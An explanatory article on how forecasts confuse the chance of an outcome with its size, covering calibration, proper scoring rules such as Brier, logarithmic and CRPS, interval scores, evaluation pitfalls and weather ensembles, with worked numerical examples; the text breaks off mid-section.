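# How the chance of an outcome is confused with its size in AI forecasts

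## How likely and how much are different questions

A forecast can address how likely an event is or how large an outcome will be. The first is a chance, the probability that a stated event happens, such as a share price ending the year higher than it began. The second is a size, or magnitude, measured in units such as points, millimetres or dollars. People sometimes mistake one for the other. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now answer both kinds of question, and they may make the same mistake because they learn from text that people wrote. The people who evaluate these models may also make it, and may build it into their scores.

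A 70% chance of rain could mean either drizzle or a downpour. UGA Extension, the University of Georgia's public advisory service, warns that a chance-of-rain forecast does not indicate how much rain will fall or how long it will last.

Flood estimates can include a confidence as well as a chance and a size. In *100-Year Flood* (2010), the US Geological Survey (USGS) estimates that the Big Piney River in Missouri has a 1% chance in any one year of reaching a peak flow of 44,300 cubic feet per second. The 1% is a chance and the 44,300 is a size. Because the estimate rests on a limited record of past peaks, USGS adds that it is 90% confident that the true flow for that 1% chance lies between 36,600 and 56,400. A confidence is a stated probability that an answer is right or that a range contains the true value, so the 90% is not a size, even though the range is in cubic feet per second.

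The 1% is also an exceedance probability, the chance that a quantity ends above a given threshold. Such a number means little without a stated threshold and period. USGS calculates that a house on the edge of that flood zone has a 26% chance of at least one such flood over a 30-year mortgage (1 − 0.99³⁰). The longer period raises the chance from 1% to 26% but doesn't change the size of the flood. The popular name "100-year flood" obscures this by making a yearly chance sound like a timetable, and USGS now encourages people to say "1-percent annual exceedance probability flood" instead.

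### Two forecasts of a gain

Any chance or expected size is a property of an outcome distribution, the full set of possible values of a quantity with their probabilities. The most familiar is the normal distribution, or bell curve. Its mean and standard deviation define it completely. The mean is the expected value, and the standard deviation measures how widely outcomes spread around it.

Take two normal forecasts of a gain in dollars. Forecast A has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Forecast B has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 20. To find the chance of any gain at all, count how many standard deviations separate the mean from zero, then look up how much of a bell curve lies above that point:

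chance of a gain = Φ(mean ÷ standard deviation)

Φ is the normal cumulative probability, which any statistics package can compute. The ratio is 2 for A and 0.5 for B, so the chance of a gain is 97.7% for A and 69.1% for B. A is more likely to produce a gain, but its forecast gain is smaller. For a threshold other than zero, the ratio is the mean minus the threshold, divided by the standard deviation.

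| | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain | 1 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 20 |
| Chance of any gain | 97.7% | 69.1% |
| Chance of a gain above 2 | 2.3% | 65.5% |
| Chance of a loss above 10 | practically zero | 15.9% |
| 90% prediction interval | 0.2 to 1.8 | −22.9 to 42.9 |

Which bet is more likely to pay off depends on how large a gain counts as paying off. A is more likely to clear a threshold below about 77 cents, and B is more likely to clear a higher one. B has the larger expected gain, but it isn't the better bet for everyone because it also has roughly a one-in-six chance of losing more than 10 dollars.

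### When one number gives the other

It is not always a mistake to infer size from chance. Urminsky, Shen and Nero (2018), in *High Chances and Close Margins*, point out that if outcomes follow a normal distribution with a known variance (the square of the standard deviation), the chance of a positive outcome and the expected margin each determine the other. Running the formula backwards gives

expected size = standard deviation × Φ⁻¹(chance)

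where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations.

Basketball comes close to meeting the condition. Urminsky and colleagues list forecasts that the website FiveThirtyEight published for four professional games in October 2017. The favourites had an 84% chance of winning and an expected lead of 10 points in the first game, 71% and 5.5 points in the second, 59% and 2.5 points in the third, and 54% and 1 point in the fourth. Applying the formula to each pair gives an implied standard deviation between 9.9 and 11 points, a difference that rounding could explain. A fan who knew that the standard deviation was about 10 points could therefore estimate the expected lead from the chance of winning fairly reliably.

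The same habit fails when applied to A and B, because their spreads differ by a factor of forty. A 97.7% chance of a gain means an expected gain of 1 dollar at A's spread and 40 dollars at B's. The chance gives only the ratio of the mean to the spread. If the spread were always half the mean, for example, the chance of a gain would be 97.7% whether the expected gain was one dollar or a million.

The expected result also depends on the shape of the distribution. A bet with a 95% chance of winning 1 dollar and a 5% chance of losing 100 dollars will very probably win, but its expected result is a loss of about 4 dollars. A formula that assumes a bell curve could not derive that loss from the 95% chance of winning.

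Even someone who knows the spread and shape of the possible outcomes can misjudge the chance of winning from the expected lead, because the relation between them isn't linear. With a standard deviation of 10 points, an expected lead of 10 gives about an 84% chance of winning, and doubling the lead to 20 raises the chance only to 97.7%. In elections, vote share and chance of winning are also easy to confuse because both are percentages. Four days before the 2016 US presidential election, FiveThirtyEight had Hillary Clinton ahead by 51.5% to 48.5% and gave her a 64% chance of winning. A reader who mistook the 64% for a vote share would have expected a landslide. Urminsky and colleagues note that forecasters that year disagreed less about the predicted vote share than about the chance of winning it implied, partly because the Electoral College complicates the conversion.

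### Ranges for averages and ranges for outcomes

The last row of the table gives prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain a single future outcome with a stated probability. *Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) gives the usual formula as the point forecast plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation of the forecast error. For a 90% interval under a normal distribution, the multiple is 1.645. A confidence interval looks the same on the page, but it expresses how precisely someone has estimated a fixed quantity, such as an average. A prediction interval has to allow for that imprecision and also for the random variation of the future observation (Weisstein, *Prediction Interval*).

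An average can be known precisely even when single outcomes vary widely. *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) describes a game in which players slide boulders across ice. An ordinary boulder goes 100 metres on average and a special one 104, both with a standard deviation of 15.3 metres. After 1,000 slides of the special boulder, the uncertainty about its average (the standard error) is 15.3 divided by the square root of 1,000, or about half a metre. The 95% confidence interval for the average therefore runs from roughly 103 to 105 metres, while the 95% prediction interval for the next slide runs from 74 to 134. More slides would narrow the confidence interval towards zero but wouldn't reduce the variation between single slides. The special boulder beats an ordinary one only 57% of the time.

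The Big Piney range is a confidence interval in this sense, because it concerns where the 1% level lies. In most years the river's actual peak will fall below the entire range. Chatfield warns that prediction intervals tend to be too narrow in practice, because forecasters compute them as if they had the right model and the world would not change.

### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated when the stated probabilities match how often things happen. Of many answers given with 45% confidence, about 45% should be right. The idea is broader for whole distributions. According to *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026), outcomes should be indistinguishable from random draws from the forecast distributions. A common practical check is coverage, the share of true values that fall inside a forecaster's stated intervals. About 90% of outcomes should fall inside 90% prediction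 intervals.

Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast very useful. Forecasts A and B could both be perfectly calibrated, and so could a forecast with a huge range. A good forecast also needs sharpness, which *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) defines as how narrow a forecast distribution is. The aim is the narrowest forecast that is still calibrated.

A forecaster can also get the chance right and the size wrong within a single forecast. *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration* (Wessel and Allen, 2026) splits calibration for a chosen range of outcomes into two conditions. In one of its cases, negative electricity prices, the average forecast probability of a negative price should equal the frequency of negative prices. When the price does go negative, the values should also be spread as the forecast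 implied. A utility could satisfy the first condition and still be badly wrong about how far below zero prices go. Wessel and Allen also show that good overall coverage guarantees neither condition for the chosen range.

Much of this complexity disappears for yes-or-no events. Resin and colleagues observe that the strongest form of calibration is hard to check in practice unless the outcome is binary. That may be one reason evaluators so often ask for the probability of an event, which does not include the size of the outcome.

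### How a language model expresses uncertainty

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compares four ways a language model can convey confidence, using the same questions for each. The model can hedge in words ("probably", "it might be") or state a number, such as "73%". The other two ways don't rely on what the model writes about its own confidence. A model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every candidate token, so on a multiple-choice question a researcher can read the probabilities of A, B, C and D directly. A researcher can also ask the same question ten times and count how often the most common answer comes up.

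The four measures of confidence do not agree. Terranova and colleagues tested 23 variants of open models on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by repeated sampling, hedging words and, last, stated percentages. The models favoured multiples of five, and some verbal and stated confidences fell below 25% on questions with four options, where blind guessing would be right 25% of the time. The models were small and medium-sized (1 to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the ranking may not hold for the largest systems. The ranking also changed when the models wrote free answers instead of choosing from options. Hedging words then did better than average token probability, which in free text reflects fluent phrasing more than correct content.

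Each way of getting an uncertainty estimate from a model also has practical drawbacks. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) notes that companies often hide token probabilities and that repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. Stating uncertainty in words takes little compute but is imprecise. According to research reviewed in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), people use and understand "possible" for anything from 17% to 89%.

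In this multiple-choice use, all four signals measure confidence that an answer is right, not the size of an outcome. Repeated sampling can also estimate size if the question asks for a quantity. Ten sampled answers to "how many dollars?" form a crude outcome distribution, with a centre and a spread in dollars. Resin and colleagues show that a small random sample falls short of the strongest form of calibration even when it is drawn from exactly the right distribution.

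### Four ways of confusing them

The simplest confusion is to mistake the chance of an outcome for its size. For example, someone hears that a gain is 97.7% likely and pictures a big gain. Urminsky and colleagues found that people draw more extreme conclusions from a chance of winning than from the equivalent expected margin, even though there was a correct way to convert between the two in their setting.

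A forecaster may also raise the stated probability of an outcome because it would be grave. Suppose there is a 1% chance of losing $1,000, an expected loss of $10. If a worried adviser reports 5%, the client multiplies that by $1,000 and gets $50, which counts the severity twice. It is sensible to take stronger precautions against a worse outcome, but that adjustment belongs in the decision rather than the probability. Verbal probabilities are less clear-cut. Listeners take "possible" to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia when the two are equally common. Ulmer and colleagues connect this to speakers' tendency to hedge more when the news is serious, so a listener who corrects for a speaker's tact may be interpreting the speaker correctly.

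Researchers and their readers tend to mistake a precise estimate for a large effect. The special boulder's 4-metre advantage looks large next to a confidence interval two metres wide, but small next to the variation between single slides. Hofman and colleagues found that people who saw confidence intervals overestimated the benefit, and Zhang, Heck and colleagues, in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, report that even experts confuse the precision of an estimate with the predictability of individual outcomes. Statistical significance can also be mistaken for a large effect. A result is significant when data like it would be rare if there were no effect, which may be good evidence that the effect is above zero. Replication Index's *Hypothesis Testing and Estimation with Standardized Standard Errors* (2026) argues that a significant result from a small study can support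 a claim about direction but not one about magnitude, because the same data may fit anything from a small effect to a very large one.

AI evaluators can also confuse chance with size when they use a classifier's probability, or a share of votes, as a measure of degree. A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, and it might give a film review a 95% probability of being positive even if the review is lukewarm. "It was fine, I liked it" is clearly positive, but only slightly so. Strong praise is usually easier to recognise than faint praise, so probability and degree will often rise together, much as the chance of winning and the margin do in basketball. But a sarcastic style can lower the classifier's probability for an ecstatic review without making the review any less enthusiastic. Vote shares have the same problem. About 98 of 100 outcomes drawn from forecast A will be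 gains, compared with about 69 of 100 from forecast B. Treating those shares as the size of the gain would rank A above B, although B's expected gain is ten times as large.

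## What scoring rules for numerical forecasts reward

Whether forecast A or forecast B did better depends on the scoring rule, the formula that calculates a score from a forecast and the actual outcome. Some rules score a single chance, such as the chance of a gain, while others score the whole outcome distribution. The two kinds can therefore rank A and B differently.

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) sets out the theory that much later work relies on. It treats a score as a reward, but applied researchers often reverse the sign and treat it as a penalty. The formulas below are penalties, so lower scores are better.

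### Making honesty pay

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can expect their best score when they report what they believe. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

Some sensible-looking rules fail this test. Suppose a forecaster believes that a gain is 70% likely, and the penalty is the plain gap between the stated probability and the result, counting a gain as 1 and no gain as 0. An honest report of 70% has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.42. A report of 100% has an expected penalty of only 0.30, so it pays to exaggerate. Squaring the gap removes the temptation. The honest report then has an expected penalty of 0.21, while the report of 100% still has 0.30. The squared version is the Brier score, which dates from 1950:

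Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who believes p but reports q has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is smallest when q equals p. (Some papers add up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score and changes no ranking.)

For numerical forecasts, an improper scoring rule can distort the spread as well as the chance. Gneiting and Raftery tested several rules on about 16,000 forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest, made from an ensemble of five weather-model runs. They centred a bell curve on the average of the five runs, set its width by multiplying the runs' standard deviation by an adjustable factor, and looked for the factor with the best average score. The actual errors were about 1.55 times as large as the ensemble's spread implied, so under a good rule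 the best factor should have been above 1. Under four proper rules, it was between 1.6 and 2.4. Two improper rules rewarded the forecast density at the observed pressure, or the forecast probability within one millibar of it. Their best factors were 0.05 and 0.02, which narrow the forecast almost to a single number.

A proper score doesn't test calibration by itself. Cooke (2022), in *Rewarding Honesty vs Rewarding Accuracy*, gives the example of an expert who assigns a 50% chance of heads to each of 100 coin tosses. The expert gets the same total score whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times. Proper scores are more useful for comparing forecasters. If all 100 tosses land heads, a forecaster who gave heads a 90% chance each time scores better than the expert.

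### Scoring one chance

The logarithmic score is the other common rule for a yes-or-no event:

logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

Forecast A gives a 97.7% chance of a gain. If the gain occurs, A's logarithmic score is 0.02 and its Brier score is 0.0005. If it doesn't, the scores are 3.8 and 0.955. The Brier score cannot exceed 1, but the logarithmic score has no upper limit, and a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty. This is a practical problem with AI systems. Chen and Li (2026), in *Probability Contracts*, asked a hosted decision service called Jev for probabilities in small invented worlds where the right answer could be calculated. In 20 of 990 valid reports, Jev gave zero probability to a possible outcome, which made its expected logarithmic score infinite. The organisers of FluSight, a US flu forecasting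 challenge, capped infinite penalties at 10, but the capped score is no longer proper.

The Brier and logarithmic scores also weight users of a forecast differently. Some users take a precaution whenever the stated chance of trouble exceeds the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. A cheap precaution against a large loss makes sense at a 1% chance, while an expensive one may need 60%. Gneiting and Raftery explain that the Brier score weights all these cost-loss ratios equally, while the logarithmic score puts far more weight on ratios near 0 and 1. An evaluator who cares about the difference between a 1% and a 0.01% chance therefore has a reason to prefer the logarithmic score.

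Under either rule, a forecast on the question "will there be a gain?" gets the same score whether the gain is one cent or a million dollars.

The logarithmic score can also grade a whole distribution. It is then −ln f(y), where f(y) is the height of the forecast's density curve at the outcome y, so probability placed near y but not at it does not improve the score. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) compares two forecasts of a count that turns out to be 190. The first has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and the second has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of about 27. The first gets a slightly better logarithmic score (9.37 against 9.69, where lower is better) because its wider spread makes 190 a little less implausible. The second does better on a score based on distance (87.8 against 103.9). If the count were hospital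 beds, a manager preparing for each forecast's 95% level would have had 118 beds under the first and 128 under the second. Both are far too few, but the second would leave a smaller shortage.

### Scoring quantiles and ranges

Forecasters often give a few quantiles instead of a full distribution. The 95% quantile, for example, is the value that the outcome has a 95% chance of not exceeding. The usual penalty for a quantile q at level τ is the quantile loss, also called pinball loss:

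- τ × (y − q) if the outcome y is at or above q
- (1 − τ) × (q − y) if the outcome is below q

For a 95% quantile forecast, the quantile loss adds 0.95 for each dollar the outcome is above the forecast and 0.05 for each dollar it is below. The average loss is lowest when the forecast is the value that 19 outcomes in 20 stay below. The same formula can train a model. In *Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction*, Vedula, Dhyani and colleagues (2025) replaced the part of a language model that predicts the next word with one that outputs 200 quantiles of a product's price, and trained the model with a smoothed version of this loss.

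A prediction interval is a pair of quantiles, and its usual grade is the interval score, which Gneiting and Raftery trace back at least to papers by Dunsmore in 1968 and Winkler in 1972. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α:

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome misses the interval)

The interval score penalizes a forecast by the width of its interval plus 2/α times the distance between the outcome and the interval. The distance is zero when the outcome falls inside. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so the penalty is one point for every dollar of width and 20 points for every dollar of a miss. The score therefore depends on the size of a miss, unlike coverage, which is only the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals.

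Coverage alone is also easy to game. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) point out in *QuantSightBench*, a test of numerical forecasting by language models, that a model would achieve perfect coverage by always giving an infinitely wide range. A model could even look calibrated while giving worthless forecasts. If it gave an infinite range nine times out of ten and an absurd one the tenth time, its coverage would be close to 90%.

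Someone who judges forecasts by both coverage and average width can still choose the wrong one. Gneiting and Raftery simulated 100,000 steps of a process whose next value is sometimes easy to predict and sometimes hard, and compared three kinds of 95% interval. All three had coverage within a tenth of a percentage point of 95%.

| Interval | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
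| From the true distribution at each step | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| The same range at every step | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Narrowest on average | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The narrowest intervals look best on width and are just as good on coverage. They do this by shrinking to a single point when the next value is hardest to predict and being wider than necessary at easier times. They score worse than the intervals from the true distribution on the interval score.

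### CRPS as a Brier score at every threshold

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) removes the need to choose an event or an interval. Pick any threshold t. The forecast implies a probability F(t) that the outcome will be at or below t, and once the outcome y is known, that probability has a Brier score. CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1{y ≤ t})² dt

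The term 1{y ≤ t} equals 1 if the outcome was at or below t and 0 if it was above. Suppose the gain turns out to be 12 dollars. At a handful of thresholds, the Brier scores of A and B are:

| Question | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0? (yes) | 0.0005 | 0.095 |
| Above 2? (yes) | 0.955 | 0.119 |
| Above 5? (yes) | 1.000 | 0.161 |
| Above 10? (yes) | 1.000 | 0.250 |
| Above 20? (no) | 0.000 | 0.095 |

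A scores almost perfectly on whether there is a gain at all, but gets nearly the worst possible score at every threshold from $2 to $12. That range adds about 10 to A's CRPS. An evaluator who looked only at the threshold of zero would miss this error. CRPS scores the forecast on both the chance of a gain and its size because it includes small and large thresholds.

CRPS can also be calculated from quantiles. Bracher and colleagues show that if a forecaster gives many evenly spaced quantiles, twice their average quantile loss comes very close to CRPS. The threshold version scores the chance a forecaster gives for each fixed size, while the quantile version scores the size given for each fixed chance. Both lead to the same total, so CRPS doesn't give more weight to one kind of question than the other.

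Gneiting and Raftery give a third form that is easier to picture. Draw two independent values, X and X′, from the forecast distribution. Then

CRPS = average distance between X and y − ½ × average distance between X and X′

Both averages are in the units of the outcome, so a forecast in dollars gets a score in dollars. Evaluators can estimate the averages from sampled values, such as the members of a weather ensemble. If the forecast is a single number, the second term is zero and CRPS equals the absolute error, so evaluators can compare point forecasts and full distributions on the same scale.

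### Scoring forecasts A and B

For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the integral has an exact solution:

CRPS = σ × [z × (2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π], where z = (y − μ)/σ

Φ is the normal cumulative probability from before, and φ is the height of the standard bell curve. A gain of 12 dollars is 22 of A's standard deviations above A's mean. Φ is then almost exactly 1 and φ almost exactly 0, so A's CRPS is 0.5 × (22 − 0.564), or 10.72. The same gain is only a tenth of B's standard deviation above B's mean, so B's CRPS is 20 × (0.008 + 0.794 − 0.564), or 4.75.

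| | A, gain of 12 | B, gain of 12 | A, gain of 1 | B, gain of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score for "any gain?" | 0.0005 | 0.095 | 0.0005 | 0.095 |
| Interval score, 90% interval | 205 | 66 | 1.6 | 66 |
| Logarithmic score | 242 | 3.9 | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| CRPS | 10.7 | 4.8 | 0.12 | 6.3 |

A wins on the Brier score by the same margin both times, because both outcomes are gains. On the three scores that take size into account, A wins when the gain is 1 dollar and loses when it is 12. The Brier score correctly measures who was more confident that there would be a gain, but someone who uses it to judge whose forecast of the gain was better has confused chance with size.

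B's wide spread also worsens its score when the gain is close to its centre. With a gain of 12 dollars, B has a CRPS of 4.75, while a bare guess of 10, the same centre, would have had an error of only 2. But if gains really did vary as B says, the full forecast would do better on average, with a CRPS of about 11.3 compared with an average error of about 16 for guessing 10 every time.

### Units and large quantities

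CRPS has the units of the outcome, so restating A and B in cents would multiply their scores by 100, while the Brier score for "any gain?" wouldn't change. This scaling doesn't affect which of two forecasters scores better on the same question, but it matters when an evaluator averages over many questions. A normal forecast that is exactly right has an expected CRPS of σ/√π. If A and B were exactly right about two different investments, A would average 0.28 and B 11.3. Their combined average would barely reflect how well anyone had forecast the first investment.

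Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, found that large countries and epidemic peaks dominated average scores for COVID-19 forecasts. They recommend also scoring the logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes, which roughly measures relative error. If 100 cases occur, forecasts of 50 and 200 miss by 50 and 100 cases, but they have the same error on the logarithmic scale because each is off by a factor of two. When a quantity grows exponentially, logarithmic scoring penalizes a growth rate that is too low as much as one that is equally too high.

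Scoring forecasts on a logarithmic scale instead of the ordinary one can change how models rank. Bosse and colleagues rescored seven models that had forecast COVID-19 cases and deaths in 32 European locations. The models' ranking on any single forecast mostly stayed the same, but their ranking by average score over many forecasts shifted considerably. The combined forecast of the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub came first on both scales. The ordinary scale penalized models most for missing a peak, while the logarithmic scale penalized them more for missing the start of a wave, when numbers were still low.

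Bracher and colleagues defend scoring on the ordinary scale. They argue that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur should be penalized more than forecasting 2 when 4 occur, and that a relative measure treats the two alike. The disagreement is about what matters, not statistics. A hospital planner needs to know the absolute error, while someone who wants to know which model captures how the disease spreads may learn more from the relative error.

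Logarithms don't exist for zero or negative values, so forecast B, with its 31% chance of a loss, can't be converted to a log scale. Epidemiologists commonly add 1 to every count before taking logarithms, and the size of the constant affects the rankings. The score stays proper if the logarithm is applied to the forecast and the outcome before scoring, but not if it is applied to the finished score. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues, the overconfident models scored best when the logarithm was applied to the finished score.

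Qin and Andriushchenko use logarithms in the same way, applying the interval score to logged values so that questions with huge answers don't outweigh the rest. Another solution is to divide a forecast's score by that of a benchmark. Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OPENESTIMATE*, asked language models for distributions of quantities as different as salaries and cholesterol levels, and divided the models' CRPS by that of a simple statistical estimate from five data points. Gneiting and Raftery warn that a related kind of rescaled score is generally improper even when the original is proper, though for the Brier score the advantage of misreporting fades as the number of forecasts grows. Bosse and colleagues regard such rescaling as largely unproblematic. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, propose a version of CRPS that doesn't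 depend on scale.

### One total for several kinds of error

CRPS is sensitive to both chance and size, but it doesn't show which one a forecaster got wrong. A loss of 10 dollars and a gain of 12 are both 11 dollars from A's mean, so A's CRPS is 10.7 for either outcome. With the gain, A was right that there would be a gain but badly wrong about how large, whereas with the loss, A had been almost certain of a gain. The Brier score for "any gain?" separates the two cases, at 0.0005 for the gain and 0.955 for the loss.

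B scores 12.0 for the same 10-dollar loss, so A wins on CRPS even though it gave such a loss almost no chance. B had given a 16% chance of a loss at least that large. The logarithmic score favors B, which scores 4.4 while A scores 242. CRPS gives only a small penalty when a forecaster had ruled out the outcome, as long as the forecast wasn't too far from it in dollars. Bracher and colleagues note that this may be too lenient where a single badly misguided forecast has very serious consequences, and that the logarithmic score may suit those cases better.

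Breaking the total score into parts recovers some of the lost information. Bracher and colleagues use the weighted interval score, which approximates CRPS by averaging over the median and several intervals. They split it into penalties for width, for forecasting too high and for forecasting too low. When they compared two flu models over the 2016/17 season, the interval widths were similar, and most of the difference in score came from outcomes that fell outside one model's intervals. This split distinguishes vague forecasts from misplaced ones, but a misplaced forecast may still have the direction right.

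A breakdown by threshold separates chance from size more directly. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, recommend plotting the components of CRPS by threshold or by quantile to see where a forecasting method is strong or weak. On such a plot, A's poor handling of the 12-dollar gain would appear as a good score at zero followed by very poor scores over a long range of thresholds. Reporting the Brier score at zero alongside the CRPS gives much of the same benefit with two numbers.

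### The forecaster's dilemma

People usually ask how good a forecast was after something dramatic has happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) lists headlines such as "He told us so", about economists who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis. It also discusses the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. Three years later a court sentenced six scientists and an official to prison for failing to warn the public, although the scientists were later acquitted.

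Judging forecasters only on cases that turned out extreme favours those who always predict extremes. Lerch and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated outcomes in which one-third of the variance was predictable and the rest was noise. A perfect forecaster knew the predictable part and the size of the noise. An "extremist" knew the same things but added 2.5 to every forecast, although the outcomes had a standard deviation of only 1. Over all 10,000 cases, the perfect forecaster had an average CRPS of 0.46 and the extremist 2.05, where lower is better. On the largest 5% of outcomes alone, the perfect forecaster scored 0.96 and the extremist 0.79. The ranking also reversed under the logarithmic score and absolute error.

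An honest forecast of a noisy quantity has to be less extreme than the most extreme outcomes. Part of any record value is luck, which nobody could have forecast, so even a perfect forecaster will have guessed too low when judged only on record values. When the predictable part is large compared with the noise, this problem disappears and the perfect forecaster scores best on the extreme cases too.

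A scoring rule also stops being proper when evaluators choose which forecasts to score by looking at the outcomes. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 5% chance that a loss will exceed some threshold, and knows that evaluators will check the forecast only if it does. The best strategy is to report the distribution of losses given that they exceed the threshold, which puts the chance of a large loss at 100% instead of 5%. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives a retail example in which strawberries sell out by midday and a manager asks whether the forecast predicted this. The manager doesn't ask about the days when the shop expected a rush and threw strawberries away.

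Lerch and colleagues found the same problem in forecasts of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. Over all quarters, the best of four models let its parameters and volatility change over time. Its average CRPS for growth one quarter ahead was 0.292, against 0.330 for a simpler model with fixed volatility. On the roughly 10% of quarters with the weakest growth, the simpler model scored slightly better. Restricting the test to the highest inflation readings made all four models look worse at forecasting the current quarter than at forecasting a year ahead, even though the current quarter should be easier to forecast.

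Evaluators can safely group cases by forecast instead of outcome. For example, they can check calibration over every case in which a forecaster gave a large loss a 20% chance. Those cases include the false alarms, which a list of disasters leaves out.

### Giving more weight to large outcomes

Evaluators can still have good reasons to care most about extremes. A flood agency may not mind whether a forecaster can tell a low river from a very low one. The threshold-weighted CRPS serves this purpose without discarding any cases:

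threshold-weighted CRPS = ∫ w(t) × (F(t) − 1{y ≤ t})² dt

The weight w(t) depends on the threshold, not the outcome, so the score stays proper. The simplest weight is 1 above some level and 0 below it, which keeps only the Brier scores for questions about large values. According to *Weighted scoring rules*, in the documentation for the scoringrules software package, computing the weighted score is equivalent to transforming the forecast and the outcome and then computing the ordinary CRPS. With the simple weight, the transformation raises every value below the level to that level.

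Suppose the threshold-weighted CRPS, where lower is better, puts weight only on thresholds above 2 dollars. If the gain is 12 dollars, A scores 10.0 and B 3.9. If the gain is 1 dollar, A scores practically zero and B 5.0, because the score still penalizes B for having given large gains too much probability. Scoring only the cases where the gain exceeded 2 dollars would remove that penalty, and with it the reason not to exaggerate. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the perfect forecaster again scored better than the extremist, 0.018 against 0.575, under a threshold-weighted CRPS focused on the top 5%.

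Under the simple weight, two forecasts that agree above the threshold get identical scores, however much they differ below it. A weight that rises gradually avoids this. A more serious problem arises when the threshold is so high that no outcome in the test exceeds it. The forecast that gave the least probability to extremes then gets the best score, whether or not that probability was accurate. Lerch and colleagues simulated outcomes with more extreme values than a bell curve would produce, in samples of 100. As they raised the threshold, tests based on the weighted score increasingly favoured the bell curve over a better forecast that allowed for more extremes. Ordinary scores over all cases were often at least as good at identifying the better forecast, so weighting a score towards extremes doesn't make up for having observed too few of them.

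## Weather ensembles and outlooks that report chance and intensity separately

Weather forecasters usually get their outcome distributions from an ensemble, a set of forecasts of the same quantity that differ in their starting points, models or random samples. Nobody can measure the atmosphere exactly, and small errors in a forecast's starting state can grow into large errors later. Forecasters therefore run many forecasts, called members, and see how much the results differ.

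The High Resolution Ensemble Forecast, which US forecasters use for thunderstorms, has ten members. According to the Hazardous Weather Testbed's *HWT SFE2025 operations* (2025), the members come from five weather-model configurations, each run once from a recent start time and once from a start time 6 or 12 hours earlier. The configurations also differ in how they represent processes too small to simulate directly, such as the formation of raindrops. AI models can produce members with much less computation. WeatherNext Gen, a Google DeepMind model that learned from 40 years of weather data, generates 64 members by random sampling and takes about eight minutes to make one 15-day forecast.

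### Reading two days of rain

Suppose a ten-member ensemble gives these forecasts of rainfall:

| | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Members (mm) | 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 0 (eight times), 30, 60 |
| Chance of more than 1 mm | 100% | 20% |
| Chance of more than 10 mm | 0% | 20% |
| Mean | 3.5 mm | 9 mm |
| Median | 3.5 mm | 0 mm |
| Standard deviation | 1.0 mm | 19.2 mm |
| Mean if it rains more than 1 mm | 3.5 mm | 45 mm |

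Each exceedance probability is the number of members above the threshold divided by ten. The mean and standard deviation use all ten members, while the last row averages only the members in which it rains.

Day 1 is more likely to be wet, but Day 2 has the higher expected rainfall. Day 1 is therefore the greater concern for someone planning a picnic, and Day 2 for someone responsible for storm drains. Day 2 will probably stay dry, but any rain will probably be heavy. The mean alone would be a poor guide for either person, because no member forecasts the Day 2 mean of 9 mm.

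Because the dry members contribute nothing to the total, the rows are connected:

mean rainfall = chance of rain × mean rainfall if it rains

For Day 2, the mean is 0.2 × 45 = 9 mm. A 90% chance of 10 mm would also give a mean of 9 mm, so a reader can't tell from the mean how likely rain is or how heavy it would be.

Ten members give only a rough estimate of the chance of rain. If the true chance were 20% and the members were independent draws, all ten would be dry about 11% of the time. The estimate of 45 mm is even rougher, because it comes from only two members.

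### Scoring an ensemble

The sampling form of CRPS that Gneiting and Raftery give works directly on the members. With m members x₁ to xₘ and an observed value y:

CRPS = (1/m) Σᵢ |xᵢ − y| − (1/2m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

The second term depends only on the forecast, and for Day 2 it is 7.5 mm. If the day stays dry, the first term is 9 mm and the CRPS is 1.5 mm. The table compares the ensemble with two single-number forecasts, and its last column assumes that the ensemble's probabilities are right.

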